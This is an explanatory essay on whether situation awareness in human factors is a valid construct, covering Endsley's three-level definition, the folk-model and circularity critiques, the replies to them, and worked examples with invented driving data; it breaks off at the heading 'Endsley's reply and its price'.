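# Is Situation Awareness a Valid Scientific Construct?

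## What situation awareness is and what a valid construct must do

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is happening in a changing situation, what it means and what will happen next. The term comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines and complex systems. Researchers apply it to pilots, air traffic controllers, anaesthetists, drivers and nuclear plant operators, and they have argued about it for more than thirty years. Critics think it is a commonsense phrase that explains nothing and makes it easy to blame operators after accidents. Defenders reply that researchers can measure it, that it predicts how well people perform, and that designers can use it to find what to fix.

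The answer matters to accident inquiries because an inquiry that names "loss of situation awareness" as a cause may only have found a new way of saying that the operator made a mistake. It matters to the oversight of AI because rules that assign a person to watch an AI system, and to step in when it goes wrong, assume that the person knows what is going on, and somebody has to be able to test that. (The "situational awareness" of an AI model, meaning the model's knowledge of its own circumstances, is a different subject.)

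### Endsley's definition

Most researchers start from a definition that the engineer Mica Endsley published in the journal *Human Factors* in 1995. She defines situation awareness as "the perception of the elements in the environment" within some stretch of time and space, "the comprehension of their meaning", and "the projection of their status ...". She calls these levels 1, 2 and 3.

A driver in the slow lane of a motorway sees a van coming down the entry ramp (perception). She understands that the van has to merge into her lane and that a lorry alongside stops her from moving over (comprehension). She estimates that if neither she nor the van changes speed, they will reach the same piece of road in about four seconds (projection). She can go wrong at any level, by missing the van, by seeing it but assuming it has stopped, or by misjudging how fast it is closing.

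Endsley defines the term fairly narrowly, counting only knowledge of changing facts. *A Review of Situation Awareness Literature Relevant to Pilot Surveillance Functions* (Uhlarik and Comerford, 2002) gives the example of an air traffic controller, whose knowledge of where the aircraft are is part of situation awareness but whose knowledge of how many airports are in the sector is not. The definition also excludes decisions and actions, so the driver can know exactly what the van is about to do and still brake badly.

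Her model also makes awareness depend on attention and on working memory, which holds the information people are using at the moment. Both are tightly limited, but experience helps people work around those limits. A driver who has watched many vans merge, for example, needs only a glance to predict what the next one will do. This account is plausible, but if attention, memory and experience produce awareness, a sceptic can ask whether the word "awareness" names anything beyond them.

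### Knowing and getting to know

Endsley reserves "situation awareness" for what a driver knows after checking her mirrors. Many researchers call the activity that produces this knowledge "situation assessment". In Endsley's view, a test should measure whether a pilot knows about the mountain ahead, regardless of how he came to know it. Uhlarik and Comerford point out that her definition describes a state in terms of processes, since perceiving, comprehending and projecting are all activities.

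Others doubt that the knowledge can be separated so cleanly from the mental work that produces it. Adams and Pew, in *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*, accept the distinction but argue that improving the knowledge requires understanding the mental work behind it. Adams, Tenney and Pew went further in 1995 and counted both as situation awareness. They borrowed a cycle from the psychologist Ulric Neisser, in which a person's existing knowledge directs where she looks, and what she sees then changes that knowledge. Uhlarik and Comerford illustrate it with a pilot on a familiar route. A river reminds him that high ground lies ahead, so he looks north for it, and the sight of the mountain either holds his attention or frees it for the instruments.

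The disagreement affects measurement. A question about the van captures the driver's knowledge at one instant. It does not distinguish a driver who scans steadily from one who happened to look up at the right moment, and that difference will matter on the next ramp. Reserving "situation awareness" for the state and "situation assessment" for the process at least makes clear what a score is supposed to measure.

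### From pilots' talk to a research term

Pilots had the idea of situation awareness before psychologists did. Flight instructors have long said that a good pilot "has the big picture", and that pilots make errors when part of the picture is missing or wrong. Uhlarik and Comerford describe the research of the 1990s as an attempt to turn this intuition into a concept psychologists could define and test.

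The phrase "situation awareness" hardly appears in English-language books before the late 1980s, after which its use climbs steeply, according to Stanton, Salmon and Walker in *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models*. Military aviation drove much of this growth. A 1986 article in *Aviation Week* reported that two-thirds of the combat pilots who were shot down never saw their attacker. That article is one of more than 200 items that Vidulich, Dominguez and colleagues (1994) reviewed in *Situation Awareness* for a US Air Force laboratory, after the Air Force's chief of staff had raised concerns about the subject. Civil aviation also had reasons to be interested. Hartel, Smith and Prince reviewed more than 200 aviation mishaps and named lack of situation awareness as the leading causal factor. *Situation Awareness and Team Performance* cites this finding as evidence that the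 concept is important, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the reviewers decided that awareness was lacking.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods gave the best-known early warning that situation awareness was poorly defined. The subtitle of Sarter and Woods (1991), *Situation awareness*, calls it "a critical but ill-defined phenomenon", and they complained that people everywhere used the phrase intuitively, without an accepted definition. They wanted to keep the concept but tighten it, chiefly by separating it from the older idea of a mental model, a person's internal picture of how something works. They argued that a mental model concerns a device with a finite number of parts, whereas situation awareness concerns an open, changing situation with other agents who act unpredictably, so time was central to their account. They also saw that the relevant information varies so much from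 one flight to the next that a definition broad enough to cover every case may be too broad to use. That difficulty has never been fully resolved. Three years later they had lost patience with the search for the right definition and proposed treating the term as a label for a variety of mental activities.

Cynthia Dominguez, writing in the Air Force volume, listed fifteen published definitions of situation awareness. Five described it as an ability that a pilot either has or lacks, while others described a state that can come and go within a single flight. She combined the common elements into her own definition. In the volume's next paper, Michael Vidulich adopted a different definition for the laboratory's research program, one that included the capability to "forecast, then execute tasks".

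Whether a definition of situation awareness includes the ability to respond well affects what researchers can test. Vidulich says that good situation awareness implies being able to respond appropriately. By that definition, a pilot who knows everything about the situation but does the wrong thing has poor awareness, so a finding that awareness goes with good performance would be partly true by definition. Endsley's narrower definition leaves out the response, so researchers can test whether people who know more also perform better.

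In 1995 *Human Factors* published a special issue on situation awareness, which included Endsley's definition. The issue contained nine articles and, by one count that Uhlarik and Comerford cite, nine definitions. That November, about 200 people from twelve countries met in Daytona Beach to discuss how to measure situation awareness. The sponsors included the US aviation and nuclear regulators. The proceedings, *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*, edited by Garland and Endsley (1995), already include papers on nuclear control rooms, anaesthesia and driving.

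Aviation is no longer the largest field of situation awareness research. Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness*, found 2,860 empirical studies published between 1975 and 2024. Of these, 600 were on driving, 572 on health care and 428 on aviation, with fewer on power systems, including nuclear plants. Some of the studies concern robots and computer networks, so the total overstates how much research there is on what people know. Popularity is also weak evidence of validity, because a vague term can spread quickly when everybody can use it in their own way.

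The lack of an agreed definition probably does not invalidate the concept by itself. Stanton and colleagues point out that human factors has no universally accepted definition of workload, trust or safety either. Dominguez quotes two workload researchers, Kantowitz and Casper, who held that definitions are more or less useful rather than correct or incorrect. But without an agreed definition, one team may score knowledge and another skilled response, in which case their results are not evidence about the same thing, even though both sets of papers have "situation awareness" in the title.

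### What a construct is

Nobody can observe situation awareness directly. An experimenter can record where the driver looks, when she brakes and what she answers when asked about the van, and can infer from these what she knew. Psychologists call a theoretical quantity that has to be inferred from measurements in this way a "construct". Intelligence and anxiety are familiar examples. Within human factors, the most closely related construct is mental workload, the demand that a task makes on a person's mental resources. Uhlarik and Comerford thought its history was a discouraging precedent because, after 25 years of research, none of the many techniques for assessing it met all the criteria that researchers had set.

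Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named construct. Suppose the driver gets eight out of ten on a quiz about the surrounding traffic. The score may reflect what she knew as she drove, but it may also reflect a good memory or a knack for guessing where cars usually are. The quiz has what psychologists call "face validity", because it looks like a test of situation awareness. A measure can have high face validity, or give the same result every time, and still measure something other than the construct.

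Some researchers think trying to measure situation awareness is confused. Charles Billings, in the opening paper of the Daytona Beach proceedings, wrote that "you cannot measure or quantify an abstraction", and he thought situation awareness was an abstraction in the minds of the people who study operators. Taken literally, this would also rule out measuring intelligence and workload. But Billings added that investigators can evaluate an operator's awareness of the relevant features of a situation, which is roughly what Endsley wants to measure. His objection works better as a warning against treating "situation awareness", a summary term, as a thing inside the operator's head that causes errors.

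Billings also gave one of the clearer accounts of how the concept could be useful. He adopted Richard Pew's distinction between ideal awareness (a perfect match with the real situation), attainable awareness (the best that a perfect observer could do with the information available) and actual awareness. If good drivers keep missing a van in plain view, the fault probably lies in their training or in how the road presents the information. If a wall hides the ramp, training won't help, and the designer has to move the wall. The concept is useful in this way only if somebody can measure the gaps between the three kinds of awareness.

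### Reading a correlation

Much of the evidence on awareness scores comes as correlations. A correlation, written r, is a number from -1 to 1 that says how closely two measures rise and fall together. At 1 the paired scores fall exactly on a rising straight line, at -1 on a falling one, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation at all. Here are invented scores for five drivers:

| Driver | Traffic questions right (of 10) | Hazards handled well (of 10) |
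|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 6 |
| D | 6 | 5 |
| E | 8 | 7 |

Both columns average 5. Driver A is 3 below average on questions and 1 below on hazards, so the product of the two distances is 3. The products for all five drivers add up to 11. The squared distances from the average add up to 20 for questions and 10 for hazards. The correlation is 11 divided by the square root of 20 × 10, or about 0.78.

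That is a strong relation, and real ones are often much weaker. With an r of 0.3 and bell-shaped scores, about 60 of every 100 drivers in the top half on questions would also be in the top half on hazards, compared with 50 if there were no relation. An r of 0.3 can still be useful across thousands of drivers, but it is little help in predicting how any one of them will do. A correlation of any size also doesn't show that knowledge produced the good driving, because experienced drivers may do better on both measures without one causing the other.

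### The checks

Someone who wants to know whether situation awareness is a valid construct has seven questions to work through.

1. Does the term explain anything, or only relabel it? "She lost situation awareness" may mean no more than "she didn't notice the van", which is the complaint of the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel.
2. Are explanations that use it circular? If the collision is the only evidence that the driver lost awareness, then lost awareness cannot explain the collision, a trap that John Flach described in the 1995 special issue.
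3. What do the scores stand for? A right answer about the van might show what the driver knew at the time, or what she worked out once somebody asked.
4. Can anyone trust the scores? The best-known procedures, SAGAT, SPAM and SART, gather them in quite different ways, and a good one has to give consistent results without disturbing the task.
5. Do the scores predict performance? Nobody should expect a perfect match. Adams, Tenney and Pew noted that a pilot with good awareness may still fly badly for want of coordination, and that automation can produce a good flight from a pilot who knows very little about it.
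6. Do they add anything to older concepts? Crane argued in 1992 that situation awareness was simply expertise. If so, a measure of expertise would do the same job.
7. Does changing awareness change outcomes? A new display may raise drivers' scores on the quiz and leave the number of collisions where it was.

The answers may differ. Scores on questions about nearby traffic might predict collisions fairly well even if "loss of situation awareness" explained none of them. Conversely, the concept could be sound even if every existing way of scoring it were poor.

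## Checking whether the term explains or only relabels

The complaint that "loss of situation awareness" only relabels an error is part of a broader criticism of human factors. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argue that their own field is prone to folk models, commonsense accounts of the mind that sound explanatory but do not break the phenomenon into testable parts. Folk models have three identifying features: they substitute one label for another, no finding can refute them, and people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover.

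Some practitioners share this worry. Human Factors 101, a website on workplace safety, complains that "loss of situation awareness" has almost become a synonym for "human error" in incident reports. It cites the safety writer Trevor Kletz, who thought blaming incidents on human error was about as useful as blaming falls on gravity.

### What the critics took from Stich and Popper

*Situation awareness: Valid or fallacious?* (Carsten and Vanderhaegen, 2015), an editorial that introduced a later round of the dispute, attributes the term "folk model" to the philosopher Stephen Stich. Stich wrote about folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want, as when we say that a driver braked because she believed a van was about to pull out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), philosophers use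 "folk psychology" in at least three senses. In one of them it is a theory of behaviour, which means it could be wrong. Everyday astronomy was wrong about the sun going round the earth, and Stich thought everyday psychology might be wrong too.

Stich also thought that "belief" was too vague for science. In his best-known example, an elderly woman with failing memory still says that President McKinley was assassinated, but she no longer knows what an assassination is or whether McKinley is dead. There is no good answer to whether she believes he was assassinated, and Stich did not want a science of the mind to depend on one. Dekker and Hollnagel needed only the milder part of this argument, that a word can work well in conversation and still be a poor scientific category.

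Dekker and Hollnagel took from Karl Popper the idea that a scientific claim has to rule something out. "All swans are white" rules out black swans, so one black swan refutes it. A claim that fits every possible observation can't be used to predict anything. Dekker and Hollnagel call falsification "the most important scientific quality check", and they think folk models can't be falsified.

### Complacency, the worked case

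Their main example is automation-induced complacency, the idea that people who work with reliable automation come to trust it too much and stop checking it. Accident investigators have used the idea for decades. MITRE, an American research organisation, includes a 1984 DC-10 accident in New York in a list of automation accidents, with complacency and over-reliance on automatic systems among the cited causes.

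Gemma Innes-Jones, in a 2012 conference paper quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, found that writers had defined complacency in relation to boredom, overconfidence, contentment, over-reliance and "a low index of suspicion", among other things. Each of these needs explaining as much as complacency does. Dekker argues in his *Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, in a passage that the Minot Skeptical Society's *folk models* (2010) reproduces, that folk models "substitute one big term for another" when they should break the big term into smaller ones. The smaller terms here would be things that can be counted, such as how often the crew looked at the airspeed or how many faults the automation had shown them in the past year.

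Dekker and Hollnagel also cite the report on a crash in Boston in July 1973, when a DC-9 approaching in fog came down short of the runway. According to MITRE's summary, the crew was preoccupied with questionable information from the flight director, an instrument that shows pilots which way to steer. A modern investigator could attribute the crash to complacency, because the pilots relied on a faulty aid, or to loss of situation awareness, because they did not know how low they were. Both labels fit, but they are less informative than the original account, which identifies an instrument that a designer could start by examining.

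Complacency in its loose sense is also very hard to refute, because the diagnosis can fit almost any crew. A crew that rarely checked its instruments can be called complacent, but so can one that checked them constantly and missed the one that mattered, since it was complacent about that instrument. If a crew checked nothing and landed safely, it can still be called complacent and the safe landing attributed to luck.

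But researchers can use the word "complacency" more carefully, as one paper that Dekker and Hollnagel cite does. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people watch an automated system for failures while doing two other tasks by hand. People missed more failures when the automation's reliability had stayed constant than when it had varied, and the effect disappeared when watching the system was their only task. The results could easily have come out the other way. So the charge that complacency is irrefutable applies to how accident reports use the word but not to how this experiment used it. A critic can still say that the experimenters measured missed failures and that the word "complacency" added nothing to the measurement, which I think is close to what Dekker and Hollnagel want people to conclude.

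The standard example of stretching begins with a 1908 experiment in which Robert Yerkes and John Dodson gave mice electric shocks for entering the wrong one of two boxes. When the boxes were hard to tell apart, the mice learned fastest with medium shocks. Textbooks later turned this into a law that people perform best under moderate stress, although the experiment measured only how fast mice formed a habit. Complacency has been stretched in a similar way. The 1993 experiment was about missed failures on a screen, so it is not evidence about neglecting safety procedures or accepting lower standards, which are among the symptoms that Innes-Jones found in accident reports.

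### The same tests on situation awareness

"She hit the van because she lost situation awareness" clearly only relabels the failure. Endsley's three levels do better because they separate failures that need different remedies. A driver who never saw the van may need a better mirror, and one who saw it but misjudged its speed may need practice. A sceptic could object that "perception", "comprehension" and "projection" just replace one big term with three, and I think that is true of the definition taken alone. The levels become more useful once a researcher lists what this driver has to know: where the van is, how fast it is closing, and whether the lorry leaves her room to move over. The researcher can then ask her about each item and check whether her answer is right.

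That list has to be drawn up again for every job and sometimes for every scenario. By 1995 this difficulty had led Sarter and Woods to call the search for the most important contents of situation awareness futile (quoted in Carsten and Vanderhaegen). That seems too pessimistic about particular cases, since most people would agree that a driver next to an entry ramp should know about the van. But the difficulty does mean that the general term has no fixed parts, only a method for finding them in each case, and a result can be no better than the list it is based on.

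A diagnosis of lost awareness can be refuted only if the investigator's definition leaves some errors out. A loose definition can fit any error. If the driver didn't see the van, she lacked awareness; if she saw it, she failed to grasp what it meant; if she grasped that too, she was unaware of her options. Endsley's definition doesn't allow the last explanation, because it excludes decisions and actions. An investigator who follows it must be willing to conclude that awareness was not the problem when a driver knew what the van was doing and braked badly. An investigator who would never conclude this is using a folk model, even if he cites Endsley's definition.

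Stretching the term beyond aviation is a fault only when people carry conclusions over without testing them again, for example by citing experiments on air traffic controllers to support a verdict on a ship's officer whose knowledge nobody measured. Wide use alone is acceptable, since the term "reaction time" has spread just as widely without objection.

Some researchers have also changed what the term applies to. Salmon, Walker and Stanton argue in *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015) that systems, rather than people, lose situation awareness. They accept much of what Dekker says but think he tacitly assumes the version of the concept located in an individual's head, and so was bound to doubt all of it. They are right that there are several versions. But using the same term for a pilot's knowledge and for a property of the whole cockpit, pilots and instruments together, is a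 fair example of what the critics mean by stretching. Evidence about one version is of little use in judging the other.

### Studying performance instead

Dekker and Hollnagel propose that human factors researchers pay less attention to "inferred and uncertain states of the mind" and more to the characteristics of human performance. They reason that a model describes what is essential to doing a task, and its parameters determine what to measure. If a model of merging traffic includes the time gap between vehicles, researchers know to record that gap in seconds. A model built on "complacency" or "awareness" doesn't specify what to record, so researchers settle on whatever measure their colleagues use.

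For the driver, this would mean recording that she last checked her mirror six seconds before the collision, that the van was then behind the wall, and that she braked 0.9 seconds after it came into view. (The numbers are invented.) An account like that is easy to check, and it suggests that the wall contributed to the collision by hiding the van.

Describing only what people do, without inferring what they know, works less well when they aren't doing much. If two pilots sit through an hour of automated flight and touch nothing, one may know that the aircraft is descending towards high ground and be about to act, while the other thinks it is level. Their performance so far is identical. Eye movements might distinguish them, but a person can look straight at an altimeter without taking in what it shows. The obvious way to tell the pilots apart before the outcome is known is to ask them what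 the aircraft is doing, but then the researcher is again inferring a state of mind.

The Boston report's term "preoccupied" also describes a state of mind, and it is an everyday word. The account is better than "complacent" because it specifies what the crew was preoccupied with, so other investigators can compare that claim with the flight path and the voice recording. This is a reason to demand specific claims about the mind, but I don't think it is a reason to avoid such claims altogether.

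### The reply from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) gave the most detailed answer, defending situation awareness together with mental workload and trust in automation. They were also defending their own published framework for deciding what to automate. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, had attacked methods that divide work between people and machines by listing what each is better at, arguing that automation changes the work itself and forces people to adapt. Parasuraman and his co-authors felt that the word "abracadabra" caricatured their framework. They answered the 2002 and 2004 papers as one body of criticism, but the dispute over dividing up tasks doesn't bear on whether situation awareness is a valid construct.

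They first reply to the folk-model charge that researchers can measure these constructs through behaviour, physiological signals and people's own ratings, and can add computational models. This answers the claim that nobody has broken the constructs into anything measurable, but it supports their validity only if the different measures agree. If a driver answered questions about the traffic well, rated her own awareness as poor, and had eye movements that suggested something in between, at least two of the three measures would be measuring something else, which would be a problem for the construct.

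Parasuraman and colleagues then argue that the constructs are distinct from performance. If researchers ask about the van separately from scoring the driving, the two results can differ, which they could not under a definition like Vidulich's that includes a good response. Parasuraman and colleagues also hold that researchers can mark the answers against a "ground truth", the actual state of the system. This seems to me the strongest part of the reply, at least for measures that really do use separate questions, but it doesn't support an investigator who infers lost awareness from the wreckage.

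They also cite a large body of experiments. The number of studies is weak support because, as Dekker argued in a 2010 paper with James Nyce and others, constructs like these "create a particular empirical world" that would not exist without them. Once people in a field believe in situation awareness, they fund studies of it, and the literature grows whether or not the idea is any good. But this argument doesn't justify dismissing the results. A researcher's belief in the construct may lead them to quiz drivers about traffic, but it doesn't determine whether the drivers who do well on the quiz will avoid more collisions.

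Finally, the three authors deny that the constructs are unfalsifiable. They argue that a construct is not a statement of fact, so "falsifiability of the construct itself is a meaningless notion". Researchers test claims that use the construct, and those claims can be shown to be false.

### The critics' second line of attack

In *Situation awareness: some remaining questions*, Dekker, Hummerdal and Smith (2010) shifted the dispute to philosophical questions. Their short essay mostly lists assumptions that theories of situation awareness need to address, grouped under objectivism, normativism and elementarism, rather than replying point by point.

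Objectivism is the assumption that there is one true situation, which the operator's mind represents accurately or inaccurately. This is hard to dispute for the van's position but less obvious for projection, because where the van will be in four seconds depends partly on what the driver does next. Normativism is the assumption that someone can specify what the operator should have known. Whoever writes the questions decides that the van matters and the song on the radio doesn't, and in a less clear case that choice could determine who gets a good score. Elementarism treats awareness as a collection of separate elements, so that seven right answers out of ten means 70 per cent aware. A driver who knew everything except that the van was there would therefore get a high score despite lacking the information needed to avoid hitting it.

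These are good reasons to be careful about how researchers write and weight their questions, but they don't show that the answers are uninformative. School exams also assume right answers, a syllabus and marks that can be added up. People argue about all three and still accept that exams show something about what pupils know.

The two attacks are also in some tension. In 2004 critics complained that folk models fail to break a large construct into smaller, measurable parts, but by 2010 critics also distrusted breaking awareness into elements. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) take the later objection further in *The ironies of human factors*. They object to the field's habit of treating people as components of work systems, which they trace to Newton and to Julien Offray de La Mettrie's writing of 1747. The positions may be compatible, since one can break down what people do without breaking down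 what they are conscious of. But a researcher trying to satisfy both would struggle to know how far to break the construct down.

### What a refutation would look like

One specific claim is that drivers who correctly answer more questions about nearby traffic will handle more merging hazards well. If a study of 1,000 drivers found a correlation of zero, it would rule out any correlation above about 0.06 with 95 per cent confidence. If several such studies agreed, and the questions gave consistent scores, the claim would be false for that task.

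Researchers do make claims that can fail like this. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), people operated unmanned vehicles on an inspection task, and their awareness fell by about 20 per cent as workload rose. It could have stayed level or risen, because people sometimes work harder in order to keep track of things. Sometimes the prediction does fail. When the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL) tested 24 Army aviators with automation that varied in transparency, the researchers expected transparent displays to lower workload, but the displays raised it.

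It would be odd to conclude from that failed prediction that workload does not exist, and the same applies to a failed prediction about situation awareness. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, the psychologists whose 1955 paper made construct validity a standard idea, explained that when a prediction about a construct fails, the theory may be wrong, the test may not measure the construct, or the experiment may have been flawed. A defender of situation awareness could therefore explain the zero correlation by saying that the questions covered the wrong cars. The problem is common enough in this field that *The role of auxiliary assumptions in the falsification of ergonomics theories* (2010) is devoted to it.

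Parasuraman and his co-authors are right that no single finding refutes a construct, but I think they hold constructs to too low a standard. Chemists once explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. When it turned out that metals gain weight as they burn, some defenders suggested that phlogiston had negative weight. Chemists eventually gave up phlogiston because oxygen explained more with fewer ad hoc assumptions, even though no experiment had forced phlogiston's defenders to abandon it.

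The same could happen to situation awareness. Its measures might disagree with one another, its scores might fail to predict performance in tasks where knowledge ought to matter, and tests of memory or expertise might make any successful predictions just as well. These results would not contradict Endsley's definition, but they would leave no reason to keep using the term. In *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* (2014), Joost de Winter also judges such constructs mainly by what their measures predict. Defenders can answer the Popperian charge by saying in advance which results would make them give up the term. Testing many hypotheses does not answer it if they can explain away any result.

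### Whether the critique proves too much

Attention and memory were everyday words long before psychologists studied them. If an everyday origin disqualified a concept, it would disqualify most of psychology. Ribbonfarm's *Folk Concepts* (2017), a blog essay, quotes a sociologist named Cunningham who in 1961 dismissed crime, insanity and leisure as folk concepts of little scientific use. Yet criminologists can count burglaries without agreeing on what crime is in general. The essay also observes that attempts to formalise a folk concept often just produce more folk concepts. That criticism fits research on situation awareness, which had fifteen definitions of the term by 1994.

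*Folk Psychology as a Model* (Godfrey-Smith, 2005) takes a more forgiving view of folk psychology than Stich does. It suggests that people use everyday psychology much as scientists use a theoretical model, flexibly and without definite commitments about what goes on inside the system. On that view, an everyday account of the mind can be useful even if nothing in the brain corresponds neatly to its terms, so calling it a "folk model" is neither a criticism nor an endorsement. A flexible account may work well in conversation but still be a bad basis for deciding why an aircraft crashed.

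It matters more that research corrected the everyday ideas of memory and attention. Memory turned out to have parts that can fail separately. Henry Molaison, who could form almost no new conscious memories after brain surgery in 1953, got better from one day to the next at tracing a star in a mirror, though he never remembered having tried it. The everyday idea of memory gives no hint that this is possible. Research on attention has been similarly surprising. In a 1999 experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, about half of the people counting basketball passes failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walk through the game.

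Research on situation awareness has produced fewer results of this kind. Any flight instructor could have predicted that experienced pilots would have a better picture of what is going on than novices. Endsley's levels would look more like the parts of memory if experiments regularly found people who could perceive but not project, and if different training fixed each failure. Attention and memory, which have their own measures, also already cover much of what situation awareness is meant to describe. Neither concept had this problem when psychologists took it up.

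## Checking an explanation for circularity

Even a well-defined term can appear in a circular explanation, in which the only evidence for the cause is the event it is meant to explain.

### Flach's objection

John Flach, a psychologist at Wright State University, gave the objection its standard form in the 1995 special issue, a year after he published a chapter on situation awareness subtitled *The Emperor's New Clothes*. Applied to the driver, it has three steps:

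1. The driver doesn't brake, and she hits the van.
2. An investigator takes the collision as proof that she had lost situation awareness.
3. The investigator then gives lost situation awareness as the cause of the collision.

Step 2 may well be right, since drivers who hit vans often haven't seen them. But step 3 adds nothing, because everything the investigator knows about the driver's awareness came from the collision. He would have written the same report if she had seen the van and her foot had slipped off the brake.

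Adding a second psychological term doesn't fix a circular explanation. In *The danger of losing situation awareness*, Dekker (2015) gives an example he credits to Flach, in which an operator lost awareness because he was complacent, and the evidence that he was complacent is that he lost awareness. The accident is still the only observation. Dekker directs this criticism at a 2010 model by Parasuraman and Manzey that links complacency to lost awareness. But like the charge that complacency is irrefutable, the criticism applies better to accident reports than to experiments.

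### A description or a cause

Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution*, accepts situation awareness as a description of a phenomenon but rejects it as a cause. He takes this distinction from the experimental psychologist Benton Underwood, who sorted psychological concepts into levels, with level 2 concepts describing a phenomenon and level 3 concepts naming a cause. "Pilots lose track of what the autopilot is doing more often with this display" is a description that researchers can use to decide where to look, without assuming a cause. When situation awareness is treated as a cause, Flach argues, it becomes "the cause of itself", an easy wrong answer that discourages people from looking for a better one.

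In his paper for Garland and Endsley's conference proceedings, Flach compares this mistake with an old theory of heat. Scientists once explained differences in temperature by caloric, a substance they thought flowed from hot objects to cold ones. The differences were real, but caloric did not exist, so scientists dropped it and kept the calorie as a unit of measurement. By the same reasoning, researchers could keep their observations of what operators know and drop the idea that situation awareness is an inner substance that good pilots have more of.

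Billings made a similar point in the same volume. "Deficient situation awareness doesn't 'cause' anything," he wrote. He allowed that diverted attention, faulty spatial perception or too little time to take in the data might be causes. Dekker has often retold this as the broader claim that constructs cannot cause anything.

The broader remark that constructs cause nothing is true in every science, but it doesn't count against them, because the things they refer to can still be causes. A virus can cause a cold, for example, even though the concept of a virus can't. Geneticists inferred genes from the way traits passed from parents to offspring long before anyone knew what a gene was made of. When they said that a gene gave some fruit flies white eyes, they meant that something in the fly did it, and they were right. In 1948 Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl drew a similar distinction between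 two kinds of theoretical term. An "intervening variable" only summarizes a pattern in the observations, whereas a "hypothetical construct" names something that is supposed to exist. Billings treats situation awareness as a summary of this kind. Endsley treats it as a state of knowledge in the operator's head, which could affect what the operator does. A driver could fail to brake, for example, because she doesn't know a van is there.

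Billings also complained that situation awareness lumps many things together, but that alone does not stop it from being a cause. Temperature summarizes the motion of many molecules, and a rise in temperature still melts ice. "It melted because it was warm" is informative because a thermometer can measure temperature without any ice nearby. If melted ice were the only sign of warmth, that explanation would be as uninformative as the investigator's report.

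The causes Billings prefers have the same problem. An investigator can infer "diverted attention" from a collision as easily as "lost situation awareness", and either explanation is circular unless evidence other than the collision supports it.

### What breaks the circle

Situation awareness can explain an outcome without circularity if researchers measure it before the outcome, using a procedure that does not rely on the outcome. It must also be possible for the score to be high when performance is poor and low when performance is good.

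Measuring beforehand guards against hindsight. Dekker describes a verdict of lost awareness as a judgment that we now know more about the situation than the people in it did then. We can always reach that verdict, since nobody knows everything about a situation. Hindsight can also affect the list of what the operator should have known. Richard Pew, in Garland and Endsley's proceedings, rightly wants experts to set that standard independently of how the crew performed, but he lets them do it "even after the fact". Experts who have heard about the collision will put the van at the top of the list. It would be safer to write the list before the drive and have the answers marked by somebody who doesn't know how it ended.

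A measure of situation awareness can unintentionally rely on the outcome that awareness is supposed to explain. Pew describes an experiment by Busquets and colleagues in which pilots flew simulated approaches to an airport with two runways. A second aircraft seemed to be heading for the other runway, then turned towards the pilot's own. The researchers timed how long the pilot took to get out of the way, and Pew says this is very clearly a measure of awareness. It is a sensible way to compare two displays, but it can't explain why some pilots were slow to get out of the way, because being slow is what gave them a low score.

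Measuring situation awareness in advance does not prevent circularity if the score is really a judgment of general skill. In a US Air Force study that Pew also reports, commanders and fellow pilots rated the situation awareness of F-15 pilots. Forty of the pilots later flew a demanding combat simulation, and two instructors who had not seen the earlier ratings watched and gave their own. The earlier ratings accounted for 31 per cent of the variance in the instructors' ratings, a correlation of about 0.56. However, Pew notes that the original scale was broad enough to count as a rating of combat skill. The correlation may therefore show little more than that pilots judged skilled before the simulation were judged skilled again.

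Endsley's definition, unlike Vidulich's, allows awareness to be good when performance is poor, or the reverse. Flach objects to separating them at all. He thinks it would be "a major blunder" to reduce situation awareness to one stage of information processing, because perceiving, deciding and acting constantly affect one another. Twenty years later, in *Situation Awareness: Context Matters!* (2015), he was still contrasting theories that divide mind from matter with a view of the two as a single system. He compares them to predators and prey. Foxes and rabbits limit each other's numbers, so neither population is simply the cause of the other.

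Situation awareness can explain the driving if the term means what the driver knows at one moment. Flach is right that it can't if the term means the whole loop, because the driving is part of that loop. Feedback makes the research harder, but not impossible. An ecologist can count rabbits in spring and see whether the count predicts the number of foxes in autumn, even though the foxes will later eat the rabbits.

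### A hundred simulator runs

Suppose researchers run a driving simulation 100 times. Shortly before a van merges, they ask the driver about the surrounding traffic and score the answers. The run then continues and counts as a failure if the driver hits the van. Half the runs get high awareness scores and half get low ones.

| Awareness score before the merge | Runs | Failures | Successes | Failure rate |
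|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Low | 50 | 20 | 30 | 40% |

Drivers with low awareness crashed twice as often as drivers with high awareness. The correlation is only about 0.22, because many runs went against the pattern. Ten drivers knew the traffic well but crashed, and 30 knew it badly but got through. The doubling is also uncertain because there were so few runs. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the risk ratio extends from just above 1 to nearly 4.

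Now suppose that an investigator never sees the scores and looks only at the 30 collisions. In each one he finds that the driver failed to deal with the van, and he writes "lost situation awareness". If he assumes that the drivers who got through kept their awareness, his data will show that all the drivers who lost awareness crashed and none of the others did. But 10 of the 30 drivers he labelled had scored high, and he has missed the 30 low scorers who didn't crash.

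The investigator's method would give the same answer even if awareness made no difference. If 15 runs had failed in each group, the risk of failure would be 30 per cent in both, and a researcher using the scores would have to report that awareness did not predict failure in this test. The investigator would still find lost awareness in all 30 failures.

The two methods also differ in how many failures they attribute to low awareness. If the low-awareness runs had failed at the same rate as the others, 10 of them would have failed instead of 20. So even if low awareness caused the whole difference, it accounts for about 10 of the 30 failures, whereas the label attributes all 30 to it. The difference might also have another cause, such as heavier traffic in some runs, which could both lower the scores and make collisions more likely. Measuring awareness first removes the circularity, but it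 doesn't prove that low awareness caused the failures.

### Endsley's reply and its price

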